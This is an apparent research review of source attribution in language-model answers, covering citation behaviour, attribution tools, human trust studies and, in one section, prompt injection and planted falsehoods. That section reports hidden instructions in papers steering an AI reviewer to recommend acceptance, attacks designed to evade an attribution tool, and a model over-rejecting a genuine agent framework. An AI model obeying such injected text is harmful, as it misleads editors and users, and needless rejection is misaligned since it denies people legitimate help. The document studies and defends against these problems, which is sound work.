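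Looking only at the disputed number helps because most words in a sentence give no evidence of where the sentence came from. In "The films began in 1977", only the year could show whether the model knew the answer. But the researchers knew which number they had changed, and when the method had to find the suspicious number itself, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

An entailment model that read only the cited passage had an AUROC of just 0.53, close to chance, which is mostly evidence that these small entailment models are poor at comparing numbers. Abbas and colleagues instead argue that support checks cannot detect answers from memory, because the language model picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That is right in ordinary use, but in this experiment the researchers had changed the passages to contradict every claim from memory. A careful reader would have seen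 at once that the cited passage gave a different number, but the entailment model failed to detect the difference.

### Known is not the same as used

Even the best method in the table doesn't measure whether the model took the value from a passage. It checks how confidently the model would predict the value with no passages, which shows what the model already knew. But the model may have known the date and still have taken it from the passage.

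Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the passages even when it could produce the original value without them. It could do so for 220 of the claims. When the passages were changed, it still gave the original value for only 29 of these and followed the passages for the other 191. Of the 205 claims whose value it could not produce, it gave the original for six. Being able to produce the value without context therefore made an answer from memory more than four times as likely. On the 220 claims where the model could do this, the method's AUROC fell to 0.65. These are the cases where a reader would want to know which source the model used.

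Signals measured with the passages in place were no better than chance on five of the six models. Once the model has read a passage that agrees with its memory, it is confident either way.

It may not always make sense to ask which source the model used. Suppose the model would have answered "60 days" from either the lease or its memory alone. Removing either one would not change the answer, just as with pages 31 and 90. Changing the lease to 45 days shows which source the model follows when the two conflict, but it may behave differently when they agree. For the 191 claims that followed the altered passages, the model might have used both sources when the passages were intact. Abbas and colleagues leave separating knowledge from use as an open problem, and they conclude that their detector is not accurate enough to act on.

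### Citations that follow the words

If models so readily cite documents for claims that come from memory, something other than the claim's origin must prompt the citation. Wallat and colleagues suspected that Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, was matching words. To test this, they took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked the question again.

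When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was chosen at random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The added words supplied no evidence, so these citations misidentified the source. But the document that originally supported the phrase was still in the context, so the model could have read the fact there and attached a second, mistaken citation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model chooses citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that its answers came from memory.

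van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant one-sentence document or an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them made the model start a citation. In the early layers, the model appears to mark "Uganda" in the question as a name that also occurs in the document, and this mark affects whether it cites. The model's internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

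A 20% boost to the parts of the model that promote citation restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. So changing whether this model cites need not change what it answers, which fits the idea that citing and answering run side by side. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not say how much the two processes overlap. They studied one small model, mostly with a single document.

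### Signals inside the model

Attention-based tools can give a high score to a passage that did not supply the answer, which is the opposite weakness from tools that remove passages. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) made models answer from memory by replacing the answer in the context with something useless, such as a hyphen in place of "Seattle". The models, which included Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, still gave the original answer, but one attention head kept attending to the place where the answer had been.

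The head seems to locate the place in the text that is relevant to the question, whether or not the model uses what is there. When Basu and colleagues increased the attention to that place in a few layers, 92% of the answers switched to the text in the context. A hyphen is an odd thing to find in a document, so the same head may behave differently when the passage contains a believable answer.

This weakness could be useful to the tenant. An attention-based tool might return page 74 for the sentence about rent even if the model wrote that sentence from memory. The tool would be wrong about what influenced the model, but the tenant could still use that page to check the sentence.

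In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with and without a passage supplied. They used the difference to predict whether the passage came from an old version of Wikipedia, which the models had probably trained on, or a newer one. Their predictions had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on the probability of the text.

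Yu and colleagues state that this detects exposure in training and does not show which source a given answer used. It may not isolate exposure either. The newer passages date from after February 2018 and the models from 2023 or later, so the models may well have trained on many of those passages too. Some of the signal could come from differences between older and newer text. On another dataset, detection fell to chance.

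The simplest approach is to ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines what determines the reply, using OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A model stores calculations for the text it has processed, and the researchers altered these after the model had answered but before asking it about the source. Removing or replacing the stored calculations for the document never changed the reply. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer, one with a relevant document and one without, and copied the stored calculations for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every reply switched to match the run that the calculations came from.

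So the models drew on a trace left by the process of answering, rather than rereading the document and making up a plausible story about the source. But the trace may reflect only that a relevant document was available. A model that knew the capital of France said that "Paris" came from the document whenever the document mentioned it, and the experiment does not show whether that was true. The researchers also kept only the runs in which the model's original reply matched the expected one, so the results do not measure how accurate such replies are.

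Another option is to train a classifier on a model's internal states, an approach *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as lightweight. The classifier needs training examples whose origin is known, and it may not carry over to new kinds of questions. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, found internal signals that affect which source a model follows when the two conflict. Signals identified on the task being tested closed 57% of the gap between following one source and following the other, compared with 9% for signals from a different task. A classifier that works for questions about capitals might therefore work poorly for questions about leases.

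### Does the origin matter if the passage supports the statement?

There is a good argument that a low score does not make an answer unreliable. The tenant wants to know when rent stops. If page 74 says that rent is payable until the notice period ends, the tenant can rely on the model's answer saying so, whether the model read page 74 or remembered similar leases. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues' standard for support does not depend on where the answer came from. On this view, a low score only means that the tool did not save the tenant any reading, and an ordinary search for supporting text could still find the page.

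Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. That seems too strong, because a clause in the lease binds the landlord however the model arrived at its answer. But a narrower version of the argument holds up. A model that already has an answer may cite a passage that agrees with it and pass over one that does not. If page 31 gives 60 days and an amendment on page 111 changes it to 30, a model that has learned that 60 days is the usual period could cite page 31. The tenant would read that page, find that it supports the answer, and never see the amendment. A model that works from the lease could also miss the amendment, but one that is not using the lease would find it only by luck.

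Where an answer came from also matters to readers who cannot judge for themselves whether a document supports it. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complex and simply comparing the text may not be enough. Van Dort and Heuss describe a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. A patient who cannot follow the document may trust the answer because it seems to come from there, but that trust has no basis if the answer came from training, even when the answer is right.

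Finally, where a model's answers come from can indicate how it will do on statements that nobody checks. Suppose a letting agent tests a model on 50 standard leases and finds that the lease supports every answer. If the model read the leases, the agent has good reason to expect it to handle an unusual one. But if it answered from memory, it may have been right only because the leases were standard, and it could give the wrong answer to a tenant with an unusual notice period. The agent can check which it did, without attribution scores, by changing the notice period in a few leases and asking again.

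## What if the attributed source is itself false or planted?

A statement can pass the attribution test and still be false if its source is wrong. For example, the tenant's forgotten letter had made page 31 out of date.

Answers from the web rely on pages that anyone could have written, unlike a lease, which both the landlord and the tenant signed. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) argues that the problem of unreliable sources will outlast fabricated references, which are becoming rarer as models improve, because even a system that cites flawlessly depends on the quality of what it cites. A service can restrict itself to trusted documents, but then it cannot answer questions that those documents don't cover.

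### Jokes, mistakes and contradictions

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which summarizes search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. The advice came from a joke on Reddit. Wang and colleagues collected 303 comments from the discussion and used TracLLM, running on Llama-3.1-8B, to find the comment most responsible for the answer. TracLLM identified the joke, which recommended "Elmer's school glue".

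A support check would pass this answer, since the comment does recommend glue, but most people who read the comment would realize it was a joke. Attribution helps here by showing readers the comment's tone and the website it appeared on, whereas in the email example it shows the tenant that the statement and the passage disagree. A tool should therefore show each passage's origin and date along with its text. This won't expose every mistake, because an old price list with no date looks just like a current one.

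Sources can also contradict one another. *ConflictRAG* (2026) points out that an ordinary retrieval system may answer from contradictory passages without mentioning the conflict. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested two models and found that answers became less reliable even when only part of the context was false.

The highest-scoring passages won't reveal such a conflict, because they made the statement more likely. A passage that contradicts the statement may have a negative score. Suppose that removing the amendment on page 111, which gives 30 days, raises the probability of "60 days" from 0.7 to 0.9. The amendment's leave-one-out score is then ln(0.7 / 0.9), or about −0.25. A tool that also showed the passage with the most negative score would show the amendment, unless the amendment had no effect on the model.

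The model's internal activations may also show that passages conflict. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, gave 16 models passages of invented facts that answered a question, lacked the answer or contradicted each other. A classifier that used the models' activations distinguished these cases better than prompting did. A gate could use this signal to warn the tenant that the passages disagree, but the tenant would still have to find out which was right.

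### Text planted to steer the answer

Some people write text to change a model's answer. They may inject an instruction about what the model should write, or plant a passage that looks ordinary but states something untrue.

Attribution is well suited to finding injected instructions, because they do harm only if they influence the model, which is what the tools measure, and they are usually obvious to anyone who reads them. The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for praise. To test AttnTrace on this problem, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review an 18,350-word paper containing such an instruction, and the review strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, using Llama-3.1-8B in place of GPT-4o-mini, gave its highest score to the 100-word segment that contained the instruction. An editor who read that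 segment would know to discard the review, even without understanding the paper.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked injected instructions first more than 95% of the time, but the rate depended on the model. With Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the instruction first in 90 of 91 cases. With Phi-3-mini and single Wikipedia articles as the context, it did so in 90% of cases with handwritten instructions and 85% with computer-generated ones, but each of these percentages is based on only about 20 cases.

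In one miss, the planted instruction still ranked in the top three. It only made Phi-3-mini add a mistaken reference to 10-ball, a form of pool, to an otherwise reasonable answer about a pool player, and readers are less likely to notice such a small change. In another miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite returned a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the article contained no planted text, so ContextCite may have found the real cause of the refusal.

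Planted falsehoods are harder for a reader to recognize, but attribution tools can still trace them. In the timing test described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B received 50 passages, five of them planted. On HotpotQA, AttnTrace found 95% of the planted passages (a precision and recall of 0.95), compared with 80% for TracLLM. Picking five passages at random would find about 10%.

One bad page among many good ones is probably a more common problem. When Wang and colleagues planted a single falsehood, TracLLM's top five passages included it 92% of the time. The other four passages were harmless, so a reader would still have to work out which one to distrust.

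A reader who finds a bad passage can remove it and ask again. In a HotpotQA test with three planted falsehoods per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave the planted answer 68% of the time. Removing the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest cut this to 19%, close to the 17% rate with nothing planted.

### Attribution before detection

Software can look for injected instructions too, but some detectors work poorly on long documents. Running attribution first avoids this problem, because the detector then checks only the passages that most influenced the answer.

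Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue documents averaging 11,214 words. DataSentinel, a detector not trained on long contexts, flagged every document, clean or not. When it checked only AttnTrace's top three passages, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed up to 21% of the injected instructions, depending on their type. A second detector, AttentionTracker, also improved. Its false alarm rate fell from 13% to 6%, and its miss rate on the basic type of instruction fell from 64% to 21%.

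With a 6% false-positive rate, most alarms would be false if injected instructions are rare. If one document in 100 contained an instruction that changes the answer, and the detector caught 79% of these, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. But each alarm comes with three 100-word passages, which a person can read in a little over a minute.

These detectors look for instructions, so they offer no protection against a planted falsehood or an honest mistake.

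### What changes when nobody knows the answer is wrong

The tracing tests mostly start from an answer that someone already knows is bad. TracLLM and AttnTrace are designed to investigate an attack after a user or fact-checker has reported a wrong answer. The tenant, however, has a plausible answer and no reason to suspect it. The tool returns its top passages whether or not any of them is false.

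Readers must also recognize a bad passage when they see it, so a recall of 0.95 does not mean they have a 95% chance of catching the problem. If the tool returned a planted falsehood 92% of the time and readers recognized half of those, they would catch 46%. Readers might also reject some good passages, and the tracing tests do not measure how often. The detector experiment is more informative on this point because it included clean documents.

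Asking a model to name its own sources takes less computation than tracing them, but planted text can steer the reply. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages and an answer and asked which passages had led to it. On HotpotQA, its precision in finding planted falsehoods was 0.88, higher than TracLLM's. When the planted passages also contained text meant to influence the citations, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.55. On MS-MARCO, a set of search-engine questions, it fell from 0.77 to 0.37. GPT-4o chose these citations for an answer that was already written, but citations that a model writes as it answers are probably open to the same manipulation.

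Planted text may be harder to hide from a tool that measures influence, because it has to influence the model to work. Wang and colleagues tried to create text that would mislead Llama-3.1-8B while drawing little of the model's attention, and their tool, AttnTrace, ranked that text first every time the attack succeeded. But they were attacking their own tool, and someone else might find a better method.

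### Can models judge the quality of a source?

To catch false sources, a gate also needs an estimate of the source's reliability. The simplest approach is to rate sources by type. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its source type. A forum post with a similarity of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5 would score 0.40, below a government page with a similarity of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.9, which would score 0.63. The method would still give an outdated government page a high reliability score, and its tests covered only cases where the source type identified the unreliable documents.

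Language models can often identify which of two sources is better, but they don't reliably apply that judgment. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to fan fiction. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows the range of their failure rates across source types.

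| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only source is unreliable | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Answer correctly when a reliable source contradicts an unreliable one | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Write a summary without using the unreliable source | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

The reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, did much better when they had a reliable source for comparison. With one, o3 failed at most 8% of the time for all but one pair of sources. But when its only source was unreliable, o3 almost always repeated the source's claim. The gate would pass that claim because the source both produced and supports it. A reader who saw "fanfiction.net" above the passage would probably reject the claim.

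In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the point that fan fiction was not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant program that appeared only in the fan fiction. Having a model rate each attributed source in a separate step may therefore work better than expecting its answer to reflect its judgment of the sources. Reliable and unreliable sources are usually harder to tell apart than an encyclopedia and fan fiction. On real news articles, where the sources look more alike, GPT-4o failed 29% of the time when two sources disagreed, compared with an average of 20% on the invented documents.

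Newer models vary widely in how easily planted pages mislead them. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as search agents on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended what the planted pages promoted, while GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. The planted pages always appeared in the search results, so these rates do not show how often ordinary searches go wrong.

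A model can also have a low rate because it rejects too much. In a separate test involving add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases where nothing had been planted. When planted pages misled a model, it rated its own answer 0.31 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than an independent model did. A gate should therefore not rely on the model that wrote the answer to judge the sources.

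In *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026), a single false article misled GPT-5 most of the time. The benchmark consists of thousands of invented articles, so models cannot answer from memory. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of questions correctly with ordinary search results and 18.2% when a plausible false article appeared first. The true articles were still available and GPT-5 could keep searching, but the models seldom searched much further and remained confident when they were wrong. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

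Looking for a second source would often help in Shah and Ozgur's test, because several articles supported the truth while the false claim usually appeared in only one. But this can mislead when several planted pages agree. Chen and colleagues found that models were more likely to endorse a planted claim when more seemingly separate sources supported it, whereas repeating one source made no difference. A gate that only counted agreeing sources would have the same weakness, so it would also need to check whether the sources are independent.

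### Can people do it?

There is much less evidence about people. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* cites research from 2007 to support the view that readers judge the credibility of web pages unevenly. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, opening more web pages did not make participants more accurate, but they had to find and search whole pages themselves. They might do better at judging a few attributed sentences shown with the website and date.

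People's one advantage over the tools is that they may know about documents the model never received. For example, seeing the date on the lease might remind the tenant of the forgotten letter.

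## Do people judge answers better when shown the evidence?

When a person decides whether to accept an answer, seeing the supporting passages could help them confirm right answers and catch wrong ones, but it could also make every answer look more convincing. Overall accuracy can hide the difference between these effects. If the passages persuaded people to accept every answer in a test where 90% were right, they would score 90% without catching any mistakes. Studies should therefore score people's judgments of right and wrong answers separately.

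### Citations and trust

The simplest way to show evidence is to put a link next to the answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how such links affect trust. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked a website ten questions of their own. The website passed the questions to GPT-4 and returned answers of at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations with each answer and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. After GPT-4 answered, the website found links by searching Google for the text of the answer. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, it instead showed random links from other people's questions.

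Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The paper's abstract states that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the analysis never directly compares all the answers with random citations to those with none. In the regression, trust was 0.39 points higher with real citations than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random citations than with real ones. This implies that trust was about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, but Ding and colleagues do not report whether chance could explain that difference. Their only direct comparison between random citations and none is limited to answers whose random citations participants checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that chance could easily explain.

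The gap between real and random citations is also hard to explain. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over one, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). On the others, a random citation looked the same as a real one. The checked answers would have had to score nearly three points lower to create a gap of 0.27 alone, but they were less than one point below the average for cited answers. The participants who received random links may have been less generous raters. The regression also treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences look more meaningful than they are.

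*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides better evidence that bad citations can raise trust. The experiment had a preregistered analysis plan and a large sample representative of the US population. Links and citations significantly increased trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or invented.

Trust is not the same as reliance, though. The scientists who used PaperTrail trusted the model less but relied on it about as much. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. It also notes that junk sources or broken links presumably would not help. So links can improve people's judgment, but they increase trust whether or not they are any good.

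### Highlights on short questions

A highlight saves the reader from searching a linked page. In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to repeat the question with its key facts highlighted, then write an answer that highlights the same facts. The model generates these highlights itself, as it does citations.

In the experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. The answers came from 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and half the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

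| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students accepted 28% of the wrong answers without highlights and 45% with them. They also accepted more of the right answers with highlights, but the increase for wrong answers was three times as large, so the highlights made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

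In one of the accepted mistakes, a football report described three field goals in the fourth quarter, but the model highlighted only two of them and answered "two". A student who checked only the highlighted text would have found that it matched the answer. In another case, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights can show that the numbers came from the question, but the mistake was in the multiplication.

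Part of the difference between the groups may come from how the researchers handled timeouts. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the student's verdict as "incorrect", which raises a group's score on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones. The students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often.

Students' scores also varied widely. If the two groups were about equal in size, the fall in scores on wrong answers was about 2.6 times its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance. The rise on right answers was less than one standard error, so the evidence for a benefit is weaker than the evidence for harm.

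### How often must the model be right for highlights to help?

Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, a much higher share than most people meet in practice. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the effect at other error rates with a weighted average:

overall accuracy = m × R + (1 − m) × W

Highlights raised the share of right answers that people judged correctly by 5.66 percentage points, but lowered the share of wrong answers they judged correctly by 17.38 points. If m is the share of answers that are right, people's overall accuracy changes by 5.66m − 17.38(1 − m) points, which is zero when m = 17.38 / 23.04, or about 0.75. Highlights therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are right.

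Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 benchmarks. But estimated accuracy fell for all five models on SpartQA, a spatial reasoning test on which the models answered only 47% to 72% of questions correctly.

Overall accuracy can also rise while more mistakes get through. Suppose 90 of every 100 answers are right.

| Per 100 answers | Without highlights | With highlights |
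|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1 | 14.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 7.2 | 5.5 |

Overall accuracy rises from 78.2% to 81.5%. Per 100 answers, people reject about five fewer right ones but accept 4.5 wrong ones instead of 2.8. This is an improvement only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The tenant who rejects a right answer may spend a few more minutes reading the lease, while accepting the sentence about email could cost extra rent.

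The 75% figure depends on the measured gain on right answers, which may be due to chance. If highlights don't help people judge right answers, they lower people's overall accuracy whenever the model makes any mistakes.

### Highlights on web pages and agents' records

Some of the same researchers got a better result with PageGuide, a browser extension that highlights evidence on the web page itself. Clicking a reference in the answer scrolls the page to the highlighted text or image. In *PageGuide*, Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 92 students each do eight tasks, four with the highlights and references and four without, with up to three minutes per task. Half of the tasks were to find evidence on a long, crowded page, and the other half were to check an agent's work across several steps. Gemini models wrote the answers and chose the evidence to highlight.

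*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that does a similar job after an agent has finished. GPT-5.4 reads the agent's log and picks out the pages the answer is based on. HANSEL then reopens those pages with the agent's filters and search terms restored and the evidence highlighted. In the study, 14 participants each attempted eight tasks, half with HANSEL and half with ordinary source links. They could see the agent's full list of steps in both cases. They had to submit the right answer, so they had to correct the agent's mistakes as well as notice them.

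| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without PageGuide | 71% | 60% | 73 seconds |
| With PageGuide | 86% | 70% | 67 seconds |
| Without HANSEL | 89.3% | 60.7% | 168 seconds |
| With HANSEL | 96.4% | 67.9% | 130 seconds |

PageGuide helped students judge both right and wrong answers more accurately, though students using it still accepted 30% of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance, but Nguyen and colleagues do not test the increase for wrong answers separately. With PageGuide, students confirmed right answers in 71 seconds instead of 82, but spent about as long on wrong answers as they did without it. The times for the groups of tasks do not average to the overall times, so small differences in time mean little.

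HANSEL's effect on accuracy is much less certain. Participants using it made two more correct submissions out of 28 on right answers, and two more out of 28 on wrong answers. The combined gain is not statistically significant. The time saving is significant. The times in the table cover only tasks that participants got right.

Participants' confidence in their answers rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Some of this confidence may have been justified, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it separately for right and wrong answers. They noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct. An agent that searches for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit can still sort the results by price and apply the student filter, so its work looks right to someone who doesn't read the location.

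### When the highlights are poor

PageGuide and HANSEL both show evidence that a large model selected. Radevski and colleagues also tested what happens when the selection is bad. Their 12 participants judged answers against a supplied text with good highlights, poor highlights or none. Two small Llama models, each with 1 billion parameters, chose the highlights after the answers were written. One had been trained for the task using a method called SynQA, and the other had not.

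| Highlights | Time per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171.8 seconds | 84.1% |
| From the trained model | 148.6 seconds | 86.4% |
| From the untrained model | 163.4 seconds | 77.3% |

Good highlights saved 23 seconds per answer, but with so few participants the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance. Poor highlights saved only eight seconds and cut accuracy by about seven points. On HotpotQA, the untrained model's F1 score was 9%, compared with 78% for the trained model. The study does not report results separately for right and wrong answers, so the poor highlights may have led people to accept mistakes, to reject answers whose evidence was elsewhere in the text, or both.

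A tool could instead mark the parts of an answer that the model is unsure about and leave the reader to check them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Everyone could open links or search the web.

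Scores on individual words made people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was right. Acceptance rose from 82.7% to 88.6% for right answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% for wrong ones. Scores on reasoning steps had little effect on acceptance, but people who saw them checked less, clicking links on 32% of questions instead of 56% and searching the web on 25% instead of 34%. None of the displays significantly improved people's accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

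Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores were too optimistic to help, since models are often confident when they are wrong. These displays contained no evidence, so we can infer little from them about highlighted passages. But they do show that people may use information about an answer's reliability instead of checking the answer.

### Does the evidence make checking easier?

Showing people more information often fails to help them judge AI advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice. For example, if an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person who doubts this has to solve the maze, unless the AI also draws the path, which takes only a moment to follow.

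Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of verification. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit. The remaining three were unclear because people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves, after the results were known.

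They also distinguish between two uses of highlighted text. If an AI judges that a review is positive, highlighting the words that most influenced that judgment doesn't show whether it is right, and may only reassure the reader. If the AI answers a factual question from a trusted source, highlighting the passage that contains the answer lets the reader verify it. An attribution tool that measures influence finds the same kind of text as the highlights in the review example. For the lease, though, the page that led the model to write "60 days" is also where a reader can check that answer. If the tenant asked instead whether the lease was fair, the tool could return the clauses that influenced the model's verdict, but reading them wouldn't settle the question.

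Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. They ran five maze experiments with 731 participants and a simulated AI. Explanations reduced how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers on hard mazes but not on easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers paid more.

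PageGuide's results fit this account fairly well. On the tasks with a single crowded page, students scrolled less and selected text 1.2 times instead of 4.2. They caught more mistakes across all the tasks. The extension saved time when the evidence was in maps, images and charts, but not when it was in text. The account would therefore predict larger accuracy gains for images, where checking became much easier, but accuracy rose slightly more for text.

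The HoT results are harder to explain. The reading questions were only about 350 tokens long, so checking the whole text was already easy, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts that highlights would make little difference. Instead, students accepted many more wrong answers when they saw highlights. The highlights may have encouraged an easier but worse check, in which students compared the answer only with the text the model had selected. Or students may have taken the highlights as a sign that the answer was careful, much as people seem to trust an answer more when it has citations. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both may be right.

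The field-goal question also points to a limit on what highlights can verify. Fok and Weld note that a path drawn through a maze can prove that there is a way out, but a faulty path does not prove that there is none. Similarly, page 31 can't rule out an amendment elsewhere in the lease. Highlights are therefore better suited to statements that one passage can settle than to counts, totals or claims that something is absent.

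### Has anyone tested influence scores with readers?

None of these displays used influence scores, and none of the experiments involved a document as long as the lease. In HoT and PageGuide, the model supplied the evidence in its answer. Ding and colleagues added links afterwards with a web search, and Radevski and colleagues used a separate model to find supporting sentences. HANSEL comes closest to measuring influence, because it looks for the pages an agent relied on. But GPT-5.4 picks out those pages by reading the log, without testing whether removing a page changes the answer. The agents in HANSEL's test set visited only about five pages per task.

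We might expect better results from influence scores on a long document. A good tool could save the tenant hours of reading, far more than any of the displays above did. It could also return page 58 for the sentence about email, whereas a model asked to highlight support for that sentence might choose a passage that only looks suitable, or highlight just the words "by email".

But influence scores would probably not have helped with the field goals. If the model overlooked the third one, the tool would most likely return the same two sentences the model highlighted. A reader would need the rest of the paragraph to see the mistake. Showing the text around each passage might help with a short report, but not if the missing amendment is eighty pages from the passage shown.

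### Making people look before they accept

Evidence can't help people who don't read it, so some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make them slow down. For example, the software may make a person wait before it shows the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such designs reduced reliance on both wrong and right answers. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for any company that wants people to keep using its product.

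The HoT figures show how much harm it can do to make people more suspicious of every answer. Suppose 90% of answers are right and a prompt changes people's behavior as much as removing the highlights did. For every 100 answers, people would catch 1.7 more mistakes, reject five more right answers and spend about 25 more minutes checking. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an uncaught mistake would do.

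A prompt could instead direct people to a particular passage. Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging uncertain steps or the types of claim that are most often wrong, and asking people to inspect specific evidence before they accept an answer, though their own tool does neither. Flags based on the model's confidence could lead people to check less, as they did in the medical experiment when they saw an uncertainty score for each step.

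The order in which people see the evidence and the answer may also matter. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which people who saw an AI's explanation before forming their own view became anchored to it. A tool could therefore show the tenant page 58, ask who may send notices by email, and then show the model's sentence. The tenant would have to read the clause to answer, and would notice the conflict as soon as the sentence appeared. This would take longer than clicking "accept", but the tenant would still read only one page instead of 120.

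## When does it pay to make reliance wait for an attribution check?

A gate helps when it stops a faulty statement and does harm when it stops a sound one. Suppose that missing a faulty statement costs c times as much as flagging a sound one. If a share P of the flagged statements are faulty, the average gain per flag is

P × c − (1 − P) = P × (1 + c) − 1

Making reliance wait for the check has a net benefit only when P > 1 / (1 + c), where P is the check's precision and c is how many times as bad a missed fault is as a false alarm. Precision must exceed 50% if the two errors are equally bad, but only 10% if a missed fault is nine times as bad.

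Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 statements are faulty, and that a check flags 70% of the faulty statements and 25% of the sound ones. It then flags 56 faulty statements and 230 sound ones, so its precision is 56 / 286, or about 20%. Flagging is worthwhile only if c is more than 230 / 56, or about 4.1.

The table repeats the calculation for other base rates. The last column assumes a check that catches 91% of faulty statements and wrongly flags 9% of sound ones. The best model judges agree with people on single facts about 91% of the time.

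| Faulty statements | Precision of the example check | c must exceed | c must exceed, with the better check |
|---|---|---|---|
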